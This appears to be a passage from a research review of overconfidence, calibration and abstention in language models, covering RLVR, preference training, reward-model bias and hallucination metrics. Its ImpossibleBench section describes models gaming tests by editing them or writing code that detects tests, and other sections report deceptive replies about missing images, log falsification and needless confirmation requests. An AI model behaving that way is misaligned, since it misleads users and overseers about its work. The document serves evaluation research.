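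Suppose three options are each truly worth 0, and the system estimates each with independent, normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three is 3 ÷ (2√π), or about 0.85, on average. The option with the highest estimate looks valuable only because noise has inflated that estimate. Van Hasselt's remedy is to keep two independent sets of estimates, using one to choose the option and the other to value it. In this example, the chosen option's estimated value then averages 0.

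Maximisation bias is unlikely to explain overconfidence after GRPO, which has no model for estimating values and compares each answer with the group's average instead of its maximum. The bias does apply when developers choose a model by its benchmark score. If three versions of a model are equally good and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of one point, the winner will look about 0.85 points better than it is, on average.

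### Confidence before and after training

If confidence is measured by token probabilities, training that lowers a model's entropy raises its confidence almost by definition. This is because the average log probability that a model gives its own sampled tokens is the negative of its entropy. Researchers have to test whether confidence also rises on wrong answers and whether accuracy keeps up.

Ma and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with its reasoning mode switched off, on competition mathematics for about 120 updates. Average confidence, which they define as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. But a 1,000-token answer reaches 0.88 only if the typical token has a probability of about 99.99%, which is implausible for sampled text. The figures probably include a correction for length or cover only part of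 the answer, but the description of the method includes neither detail.

The figures are also inconsistent with the calibration results. The expected calibration error (ECE) is always at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy. On AIME24, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, accuracy before training was 27.5%, so an average confidence of 88% would mean an ECE of at least 0.605. The reported ECE is 0.461, so the two results must come from different confidence figures or different questions. The rise to 0.98 is good evidence that the model's wording became more predictable, but it doesn't show how sure the model was of its answers.

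Ma and colleagues also measure overconfidence separately with positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. They say PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on AIME24, but their table lists those figures as averages over five mathematics benchmarks. On AIME24 alone, PCE rose from 0.431 to 0.505. The table below shows the averages for confidence calculated from token probabilities and for confidence the model stated as a number when asked.

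| Measure of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities, after GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated number, before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated number, after GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

PCE is one part of ECE under the printed formula, so it can't exceed ECE, but it does in the second row. This might be because PCE was calculated by dividing by the number of answers in the overconfident groups rather than by all answers. PCE would then measure how inflated confidence is in those groups, but not how often that inflation occurs.

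ECE fell on both measures of confidence. Ma and colleagues warn that ECE can fall simply because accuracy improves, so they prefer PCE. But PCE also fell for the stated numbers, the only kind of confidence a user would see. The clearest harm in mathematics was to discrimination. The AUROC of the stated numbers fell on all five benchmarks, to an average barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, so the numbers became less inflated but nearly useless for finding errors.

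When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on programming instead, AUROC rose on all three benchmarks, in one case from 0.659 to 0.788. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B on mathematics, ECE fell in nine of ten comparisons. Their results support the claim that RLVR inflates token probabilities and, in mathematics, weakens the link between confidence and correctness. This is narrower than their conclusion that RLVR degrades calibration, which they follow with a proposed training method that separates accuracy from confidence.

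Jin and colleagues provide better evidence that the loss of entropy is involved, because they varied it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave higher probabilities to its right answers than to its wrong ones. GRPO raised both and narrowed the gap. A small penalty on entropy strengthened these effects, a small bonus weakened them, and a larger bonus weakened them further. The ordering is consistent across the four training runs, but they all used one model. Confidence was again measured by average token probability, which doesn't show how sure the model would have said it was if asked.

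### Training on problems that always have an answer

Unanswerable questions test caution more directly. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, took about 40,000 competition problems and had OpenAI's o3-mini model make some of them unanswerable. In a problem about subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2015, for instance, it replaced the range with "some positive integers". Two of the researchers checked a sample of the alterations and judged about 87% successful.

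They then trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO, with the same kind of right-or-wrong reward. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Training on ordinary problems reduced the rate of such replies to unanswerable questions, in some cases by more than 80% relative to the starting rate. On UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems written by people, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%. The models already gave answers to most unanswerable questions before this training, and afterwards they did so for nearly all of them.

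The remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table lists results for ordinary training first, then for training on the mixed set. SelfAware consists of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, and AMC23 contains 40 ordinary competition problems.

| Model | Abstention on UMWP | Abstention on SelfAware | Accuracy on AMC23 |
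|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 57% → 47% |

In the three larger models, abstention recovered to far above its original level. The smallest model's abstention on UMWP hardly changed until 30% of its training problems were unanswerable. Accuracy fell most on AMC23. Most other losses were 5 points or less, but they grew as the share of unanswerable problems increased. At a 50% share, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

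The 99% score on SelfAware could reflect either good judgement or a habit of replying "I don't know" to every question outside mathematics, which would score 100%. Shi and colleagues interpret the apparent transfer from mathematics to general knowledge as evidence that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, but they didn't test the models on answerable factual questions, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

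The reward also teaches a more limited kind of caution than the results might suggest. On an answerable problem, "I don't know" still earns 0, so a model with a 5% chance of being right still does better to guess. If u is the probability that a problem has no answer and c is the chance of solving it if it has one, abstaining is better only when

u > (1 − u) × c

This training should teach a model to spot missing information. But it gives the model no incentive to withhold an answer that is probably wrong, unless the problem also seems unanswerable.

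### AbstentionBench and the stages of training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a much wider range of situations. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. Some questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, or concern events after the model's training. Others leave out something essential. For example, a dog owner states a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A small language model classified whether each response abstained, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

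None of the 20 models abstained reliably across the datasets, and size hardly mattered. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did about as well on average as the version with 8 billion. In the best-known result, abstention fell by 24% on average after training for reasoning, including on mathematics and science questions. Both comparisons were between a reasoning model and the ordinary model it was made from, which rules out differences in architecture or pretraining as the cause.

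That average rests on only two pairs, and it isn't direct evidence about rewards. The reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, learned by imitating reasoning that other models had written, not through RLVR. Imitation may pass on habits that a reward first created in the model being copied, or it may teach models to always reach a conclusion simply because the examples do.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested the effect of RLVR using Tülu 3, an open project that released a copy of its model after each stage of post-training. The first stage trains the model on example answers, the next trains it on people's preferences, and the last applies RLVR to mathematics and to instructions that a program can check. The first two stages mostly improved abstention, and RLVR then reduced it. Results for a larger version with 70 billion parameters were consistent. Post-training as a whole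 still left the model better at abstaining than the base model in most situations, so not all post-training makes a model less cautious. The exception was questions with missing context, where abstention had already dropped sharply in the first stage, before any reward for correctness. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the example answers included too few such questions.

They also varied how much a finished model, s1.1, could reason by cutting it off at limits between 512 and 4,096 tokens. More reasoning raised accuracy but left abstention unchanged on one dataset and lowered it on another. DeepSeek R1 Distill showed the same trend, while OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. The reasoning contained more expressions of uncertainty than the final answers did. Adding instructions that described when to abstain led both kinds of model to abstain more often when they should, without adding many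 unnecessary abstentions. This suggests that the models could recognise more unanswerable questions than their default behaviour revealed.

### What later models do

All of these models are old by the standards of 2026. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues repeated the comparison with six pairs of open models, most of them newer, including Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and Phi-4-mini (*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, 2026). They used 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 school mathematics problems from QuestBench, each with one necessary fact removed. They warned the models in the prompt that information might be missing.

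Overall, the ordinary versions were more accurate at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at solving answerable ones, while the reasoning versions showed the opposite pattern. Part of that shift may reflect better problem-solving, but Tsvilodub and colleagues also found that the reasoning models tended to be worse at abstaining. In a separate test on a small set of the questions, 83 people recognised unanswerable questions more accurately than any of the reasoning models. Yet the models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their written reasoning, then carried on and often gave an answer anyway. This fits the earlier finding about doubt that disappears from the final reply.

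The evidence on the large commercial models of 2026 comes from other tests. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight of them on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the right answer was among the options, abstention ranged from 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra, with the Claude models between 36% and 49%. When the researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong one, abstention rose by an average of only 5 percentage points, and the change was statistically significant for just two models. The most cautious models may well have been right to abstain on questions they couldn't answer, but a high abstention rate doesn't show that a model notices when no option is correct.

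*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tests whether models reject robot tasks they can't properly carry out, found another failure of this kind. Six leading models abstained in 41.3% of cases when an instruction referred to a missing object, but in only 2.6% when it could refer to several objects. In the GPT 5.4 family, raising the reasoning effort made models abstain less often. Current models differ so much that a single trend is unlikely. Unlike the Tülu project, their developers don't publish a copy of the model after each stage of training, so nobody outside the companies can tell how much of a model's behaviour comes from RLVR and how much from later corrections.

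### Reasoning models that state their confidence better

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the main contrary evidence. The researchers compared six reasoning models, all with about 32 billion parameters, with non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. After answering, each model chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure of calibration and discrimination they used.

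On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the ECE was 0.129 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 0.042 for the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They were almost equally accurate (71.8% and 72.7%), so accuracy can't explain the difference. The ordinary model put more than 80% of its answers in the two highest confidence levels, while the reasoning model spread its answers over a wider range. On another set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than its counterpart but still had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC.

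Despite the improvement, every reasoning model had an ECE of about 0.2 or more on that second set of questions. The count of 33 is also slightly uncertain, because the published results for QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode are identical to the last digit on all the benchmarks, which looks like a copying error. The other models show the same pattern, so removing one of the two would not change the conclusion.

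These findings are compatible with the harm that Ma and colleagues found in mathematics, because the two experiments made different comparisons. Ma and colleagues followed one model through RLVR with its reasoning mode off. Yoon and colleagues compared finished models that write out long reasoning with models that don't, and they attribute the better calibration to considering alternatives and going back over steps. Calibration improved gradually as the reasoning went on, and removing the alternatives and second thoughts made it worse. Models that don't normally write out long reasoning also improved, without further training, when examples in the prompt showed them how to reason this way. RLVR could therefore weaken the link between confidence and correctness while also teaching a style of reasoning that helps restore it.

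These results are also consistent with those on abstention, because Yoon and colleagues asked for a confidence level every time, whereas AbstentionBench mostly tests what a model does unprompted. A model can give a sensible confidence level when asked and still answer a question about a dog's medicine without mentioning that it needs the dog's weight. In the study by Yoon and colleagues, three of the six reasoning models rarely assessed their own confidence even when instructed to, so the researchers had to insert the start of that step into the models' reasoning.

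## Preference training and demanding instructions as sources of pressure

In preference training, developers turn people's choices between answers into a reward. Unlike an automatic checker, people respond to an answer's wording, so if raters like assured answers, the model learns to sound assured whether or not it is right. Experiments have fairly consistently linked preference training to worse calibration, although raters seem to dislike hedging more than they like emphatic certainty. Users can add pressure by asking for a short reply or setting an impossible task. In one test, adding a few sentences to the prompt reduced cheating from almost constant to almost nonexistent.

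### Calibration before and after preference training

The best-known evidence on calibration is a pair of graphs in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). For a subset of MMLU's multiple-choice questions, OpenAI compared the probability GPT-4 gave each answer with how often that answer was right. The two matched closely before post-training and much less well afterwards. A change in accuracy probably doesn't explain this, because both versions did equally well on average on a separate set of multiple-choice exams.

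The graphs are limited evidence. OpenAI published no details of its training method, so readers can't tell which part of post-training made GPT-4's probabilities less reliable. Users also don't see the probability the model assigns to a letter. In the same report, post-training greatly improved GPT-4's results on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and OpenAI warned that it could leave a model "excessively hedging" on harmless requests.

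*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) narrows down the cause by comparing three versions of the open model Mistral 7B: the base model, a version trained to imitate example answers, and a version that then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The paper measures confidence in an answer's meaning, so different wordings of the same answer count together. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

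The proposed explanation is that the first two stages use a proper scoring rule and DPO does not. Under the logarithmic penalty of pretraining and imitation, a model does best by matching how often each continuation occurs. DPO works on the gap between two answers instead, with a penalty of

−ln (1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap)))

where the gap measures how far training has raised the preferred answer's log probability relative to the rejected one's. The penalty is 0.31 at a gap of 1 and 0.05 at a gap of 3. If raters always choose the same answer, the penalty keeps falling as the gap widens, so training keeps pushing the probabilities apart even when the preferred answer is already far ahead.

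*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that DPO had the worst calibration of the methods it compared. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes using a model's pre-trained version to correct the confidence of its post-trained version. In the Tülu 3 project described earlier, however, the preference stage mostly improved abstention, so preference training doesn't make models less cautious in every sense. A model can learn to decline more unanswerable questions while its probabilities on the rest become too extreme.

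### Do raters dislike doubt?

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the source of confident wording in four datasets of paired answers used to train an open reward model. They counted hedges, such as "I think it's", and expressions of certainty, such as "I'm certain it's". Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected answers and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The raters leaned towards plain statements over both hedged and emphatic ones. That is enough to encourage confident errors, because a wrong answer stated plainly shows no sign of doubt.

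These differences are small, and hedging may not have caused them. People tend to hedge when they are unsure, so the hedged answers may simply have been worse.

The reward model's bias looks much stronger. When Zhou and colleagues had it score replies to questions about capital cities, plain statements averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Reward models usually learn by the formula above, with the difference between two scores as the gap. If this one did, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged replies implies that raters would choose the plain reply 99.7% of the time. In the datasets, raters chose hedged texts only 9% less often than plain ones. The comparison is rough because the texts differ, but the reward model seems to have greatly amplified a mild preference.

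Whether hedging can ever pay depends on how the reward treats errors. Suppose that hedging a right answer costs the model h points, and hedging a wrong answer saves it w points because raters mind an error less if it came with a warning. If p is the probability of being right, hedging pays when (1 − p) × w exceeds p × h, that is, when

p < w ÷ (w + h)

With w at 3 and h at 1, the model should hedge whenever it is less than 75% sure. If raters don't notice errors, w is 0 and hedging never helps. If they dislike hedging even when the answer is wrong, w is negative, and the model does best by sounding sure of everything.

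Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found this last case in reward models. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test of whether reward models agree with people's choices, and added a line stating a random confidence between 0 and 10. In one condition, the two answers were identical except for that number. The reward models consistently gave the copy with the higher number a better score, even when people had rejected the answer. This is cleaner evidence than word counts because the quality of the answer can't explain the difference.

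In two pairs of open models, stated confidence on a set of common-sense questions covered a fairly wide range before preference training and clustered near the top of the scale afterwards. When Leng and colleagues themselves trained models with PPO, ECE rose and discrimination fell, while accuracy generally improved.

The reward model's bias toward high confidence scores can't be the whole explanation, though. In the standard PPO run, no prompt asked for a confidence score, so the reward model had little opportunity to reinforce one. Training must have encouraged something more general, perhaps a confident manner that carried over when researchers later asked for a number. Leng and colleagues also ran a version in which a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a score. In that version, replacing the biased reward model with a corrected one improved calibration, which is good evidence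 that the reward model was at least part of the cause.

Zhou and colleagues found that base models from the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while versions trained on human preferences expressed certainty more often than they hedged. The researchers also gave multiple-choice questions to nine chatbots and language models from 2023. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of the replies contained any expression of doubt or certainty. When the prompt asked for such expressions, 53% of the emphatic replies were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones and 25% for random guessing. The wording gave some indication of accuracy, but a reader who trusted the emphatic replies would have been wrong almost half the time.

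### Instructions that raise or lower the pressure

An honest mistake is a wrong answer from a model that has no sign of the error, such as a misremembered date. The failure is different when the model has access to evidence that its answer is false, such as an empty attachment or a tool error, though this doesn't prove that the model used the evidence.

The instruction to guess in the SimpleQA experiment described earlier mostly produced honest mistakes, because nothing in the questions revealed which guesses were wrong.

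A request for brevity is a less obvious source of pressure. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tests 17 models for hallucination, bias and harmful content. Giskard, the company behind the tests, builds the questions from source material in English, French and Spanish, according to its post *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*. Instructions such as "answer this question briefly" made most of the models less reliable. In the worst cases, resistance to hallucination dropped by 20%, according to a Giskard passage quoted by the news site DIGIT.

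Asking for brevity may increase hallucinations simply by leaving less room for corrections. ITdaily's *Short answers increase risk of AI hallucinations* reports Giskard's explanation that correcting a false assumption takes more words than going along with it. If so, the model may have the right information and leave it out, which is worse than an honest mistake but doesn't require inflated confidence. The test compares answers, so it can't show whether the model had the right information. Phare also varied how certain the user sounded. The Decoder reported that smaller models such as GPT-4o mini were especially likely to go along with a confidently stated falsehood, while Claude 3.7 and Llama 4 Maverick were much less sensitive to tone.

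Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, varied how strongly a prompt stated the model's goal. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that in the Log Falsification test, GPT-5 behaved deceptively in 3.4% of cases when the prompt used a weak statement such as "Your goal is X", and in 21% when it used a strong one such as "Your only goal is X; nothing else matters". The test measures deception rather than honest error. The strong wording also does more than raise the pressure, because "nothing else matters" comes close to telling the model to disregard honesty. GPT-5 often recognised that it was being tested, so its rates in ordinary use could differ.

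### Tasks that no honest answer can complete

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. They started from two established benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, in which automatic tests check whether a program does what its description requires. They then changed the tests to contradict the description. One version alters a single expected result, such as from 2 to 3. Another adds a second test that requires a different result for the same input, so no consistent program can pass both. They instructed the model to prioritize the description over the tests, and counted any pass as cheating.

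The researchers gave eight models up to ten attempts at each task, with feedback after each failure. On the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases where one expected test result had been altered and in 54% where the tests contradicted each other. It sometimes edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. It also wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the result it required, or that counted how often a function had run to return two different results for the same input.

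These are rarely honest mistakes. When only one test result has been changed, a model might believe the test shows what the user really wants. That excuse is much weaker when the tests contradict each other, and a programmer has to deliberately make a function count its own calls. But the benchmark records only what the code does, so a model that altered a test and openly told the user would get the same cheating score as one that hid it.

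Zhong and colleagues then tested models on LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, changing only the instructions. The loosest of four prompts instructed the model to follow the description "and pass all tests". The strictest instructed it to examine the tests critically and, if it found a flaw, to stop and explain the problem rather than adapt the code to fit. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under the loosest prompt to 1% under the strictest, and o3's fell from above 85% to 33%. On the original, solvable tasks, the prompts made no statistically significant difference to performance.

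Both models still cheated more than 85% of the time when a second prompt left out the demand to pass every test but was otherwise the same. Cheating dropped sharply only when the prompt said what to do about a faulty test. The pressure to finish therefore seems to be built into the model or implied by the task, and instructions about faulty tests help by giving the model an acceptable way to stop.

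Two other changes support this reading. Allowing several attempts raised the average cheating rate on contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%, presumably because the honest approach had already failed. Letting the model end the task by flagging it for a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss in performance on solvable tasks. The option made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1. Prompts had less influence on these harder tasks. GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time with a strict prompt, compared with 66% with a loose one.

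### Questions about an image that isn't there

In a simpler test of an impossible task, OpenAI removed all the images from questions in CharXiv, a benchmark about charts. *Introducing GPT-5* reports that o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The table also includes three related tests from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), where the GPT-5 results are for its reasoning version.

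| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive replies, missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Deceptive replies, broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive replies, coding task with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Successful abstention, AbstentionBench | 44% | 53% |

A reply that describes a missing chart misrepresents what the model did, because it implies that the model looked at one. The prompt contained no chart, so o3 had grounds to know this was false. OpenAI counts a reply as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or actions. But the percentages don't show how often o3 noticed that the chart was missing and described it anyway, and how often it failed to notice.

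The test also doesn't isolate pressure, because OpenAI didn't compare a demanding prompt with a relaxed one. The company blames training, saying that models may learn to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward. To address this, it gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

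Those training tasks included coding obstacles, broken tools and questions about missing images, the three situations in which GPT-5 improved most. On AbstentionBench, which covers a much broader range of unanswerable questions, it improved by only 9 percentage points and still failed to abstain in 47% of the cases where it should have. The 9% figure for missing images is a real improvement, but it is better evidence of progress on a problem OpenAI had specifically trained against than of GPT-5's general caution.

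Showing hesitation can also be a fault. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* adds unnecessary requests for confirmation to the deceptive behaviours it tests for, after the company found them in GPT-5.1 Thinking. A model that asks permission when it isn't uncertain looks careful but is no better at recognising its errors.

### How wrong advice affects users

Confident errors matter most if people act on them. Zhou and colleagues tested whether people rely on confident replies with a game in which participants saw hard questions about capital cities and the opening words of an AI system's reply, then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer later. People relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time when its opening was emphatic or plain, so users evidently treat the absence of doubt as a sign of confidence. When the opening was a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the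 time.

In further rounds, participants saw whole answers and learned after each choice whether it had been right. Among the first 20 questions, one group saw five wrong but emphatic answers, and another saw five right but hedged ones. On later questions, where the wording matched the accuracy for both groups, the first group chose correctly 86% of the time and the second 98%. The early overconfident errors had a longer effect than the early underconfident answers. Each group had only 25 people, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove careless ones, so the exact figures are uncertain.

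A larger set of experiments, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), tested whether wrong advice stops people from admitting ignorance. The 3,132 participants were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, participants without AI advice declined to answer 36% of the time, and those who could ask an AI model declined 6% of the time. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. The paper had not been peer reviewed when IBM Think reported on it.

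The researchers deliberately chose questions that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. From the replication onwards, participants who asked for advice saw one of three wrong answers the model had given earlier. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the same questions correctly, except for the hardest one. The experiments therefore measure how people react to bad advice, not how often AI systems give it.

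Three later experiments added payments. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for withholding an answer. In the last experiment, the AI advice appeared automatically. The table shows each result without AI advice and then with it. Any response that was neither right nor withheld is counted as wrong.

| Experiment | Withheld | Right | Wrong |
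|---|---|---|---|
| Second, no money at stake | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% | 55% → 89% |
| Second, money at stake | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% | 46% → 81% |
| Third, no money at stake | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% | 40% → 87% |
| Third, money at stake | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% | 32% → 76% |
| Fourth, no money at stake | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% | 38% → 92% |
| Fourth, money at stake | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% | 34% → 79% |

The advice must have led some participants to give up answers they would have got right, because the share of right answers fell in every comparison. The payments correspond to an error penalty of 1, so the answering threshold is 50%. Of the answers people chose to give under these payments, between 42% and 46% were right without advice, slightly below the threshold, compared with between 15% and 17% with advice.

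Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence only in the second experiment, where it rose with the model's advice while accuracy fell. With no money at stake, average confidence without advice was 29.6 on a scale of 100, close to the 28% of answers that were right. With advice, average confidence was 75.9, although only 10% of answers were right.

Money made people modestly more careful. In the second experiment, people with money at stake asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and more of their answers were right. The researchers had predicted that money would make people withhold more answers and that AI advice would weaken this effect, but none of the three experiments showed a significant weakening. The stakes were only a few cents, so larger ones might close more of the gap.

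Marcoccia and colleagues go too far in arguing that sensible delegation can't explain the results because the advice was usually wrong. Participants had little way of knowing that someone had picked the questions to defeat the model, and it can be reasonable to trust a tool that has usually been helpful, even when it fails. Their claim that the effect comes from "mere access" also needs qualifying, because people used that access on most of the questions in the second and third experiments. The experiments do establish that having a ready answer can lead people to give it instead of admitting ignorance, even when they remain free to say they don't know.

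These experiments can't show whether marking advice as uncertain or making people pause before using it would help, because they tested neither. The earlier game gives some reason to expect that hedged advice would help, since participants usually chose to look up an answer when its wording expressed doubt. But looking it up carried no penalty in the game, and outside the laboratory checking takes time.

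## Whether newer models make more confident errors

A new model usually answers more questions correctly than the one it replaces, but it may also answer more of the questions it should decline. These two changes are easy to confuse in published figures. The most widely quoted measure of hallucination can rise by half while the number of wrong answers stays the same.

### What the hallucination rate counts

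*AA-Omniscience*, the test of factual knowledge that deducts a point for each error, now covers several generations of models from the same developers. Its 6,000 questions span 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and each needs a short, exact answer. The models have no web search, and their instructions are to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A grading model marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is then

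wrong ÷ (wrong + partially correct + abstained)

The formula does not include correct answers. Suppose one model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 30. A second model gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 10.

| Measure | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 30% | 30% |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 75% |
| Wrong answers, out of answers given | 43% | 33% |
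| Right minus wrong, per 100 questions | 10 | 30 |

The second model has the worse hallucination rate, although it made no more errors than the first and its answers are more often right. The rate is still useful, because it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. The second model declined to answer in 10 of 40 such cases, and the first in 30 of 60. But such cases become rarer as models learn more, so a rising rate across generations doesn't by itself mean that newer models make more errors.

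*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* misdefines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by total answers. Under that definition, the 54% accuracy and 88% hallucination rate it reports for Gemini 3 Pro Preview would add up to 142%. The correct definition is wrong answers divided by all questions the model did not answer correctly, which means the model answered about 40% of all questions wrongly.

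A model can also have a low rate because it has very little knowledge. In an earlier edition of the *AA-Omniscience* results, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. In late 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%, while GPT-5 had a rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39%. Haiku therefore gave about 22 wrong answers per hundred questions and GPT-5 about 49. Excluding partially correct answers, slightly more than half of each model's answers were wrong, so a user who received an answer was about equally likely to be misled by either model.

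These figures don't measure how confident a reply sounds. The grader counts a reply as not attempted only if it gives no answer, so a wrong date given with a caveat still counts as an error.

### The pattern of 2024

The concern that newer models hesitate less comes in large part from *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, which Lexin Zhou and colleagues (a different group from the Zhou and colleagues who studied hedging) published in *Nature* in 2024. They found that larger models with more instruction training avoided fewer questions than earlier models and gave more wrong answers. That fits the incentive to guess described earlier, but the article predates every model discussed below, and developers have since had more reason to count errors.

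### Successive models from the same developers

In July 2026, Meta and SpaceXAI released updates that moved their models' hallucination rates in opposite directions. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) reports that the rate for Meta's model fell from 73% to 38% in three months. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) reports that Grok's rate rose from 25% to 54% between versions 4.3 and 4.5. Meta's rate fell again a month later, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026). Multiplying each hallucination rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives the number of wrong answers. The last column leaves out partially correct answers.

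| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, per 100 questions | Wrong ÷ (right + wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.0 | 45 | 73% | 40 | 47% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 41 | 38% | 22 | 35% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 38 | 28% | 17 | 31% |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 64% | 39 | 50% |
| Grok 4.3 | 35 | 25% | 16 | 32% |
| Grok 4.5 | 52 | 54% | 26 | 33% |

Version 1.1 of Muse Spark gave 4 fewer right answers and 18 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than the earlier version. That is a net improvement if each error is penalized by more than about a fifth of a point. Abstention, to which Artificial Analysis attributes the gain, explains only part of it. The share of questions the model attempted fell from 95% to 82%, which adds 13 abstentions per hundred, while right and wrong answers together fell by 22. If the attempt rate counts every reply except an abstention, the other 9 must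 be additional partially correct answers, which are accurate but not detailed enough. So the newer version also seems to have replaced some precise but wrong answers with vaguer ones.

The next update had a smaller benefit, avoiding 5 wrong answers but losing 3 right ones. That raises the overall score only if the penalty for an error is more than roughly 0.6 points. According to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), the publicly available version then lost another 3 points of accuracy because it abstained more, and its hallucination rate fell again. That article lists Muse Spark 1.2's accuracy as 45%, but the figure was 38% a month earlier, so the evaluation must have changed in between. The direction of the last change is clear, but its figures can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

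Grok 4.5 made about 10 more errors per hundred questions than Grok 4.3 but also gave 17 more right answers. Its answers were therefore about as likely to be wrong as the older model's, although its hallucination rate had more than doubled. Whether the change is an improvement depends on the error penalty, λ. At λ = 1, Grok 4.5 scores 26 and Grok 4.3 about 19. At λ = 3, they score about −26 and −14, so the older model is better for someone who weighs errors that heavily. The two models score the same at a penalty of about 1.8.

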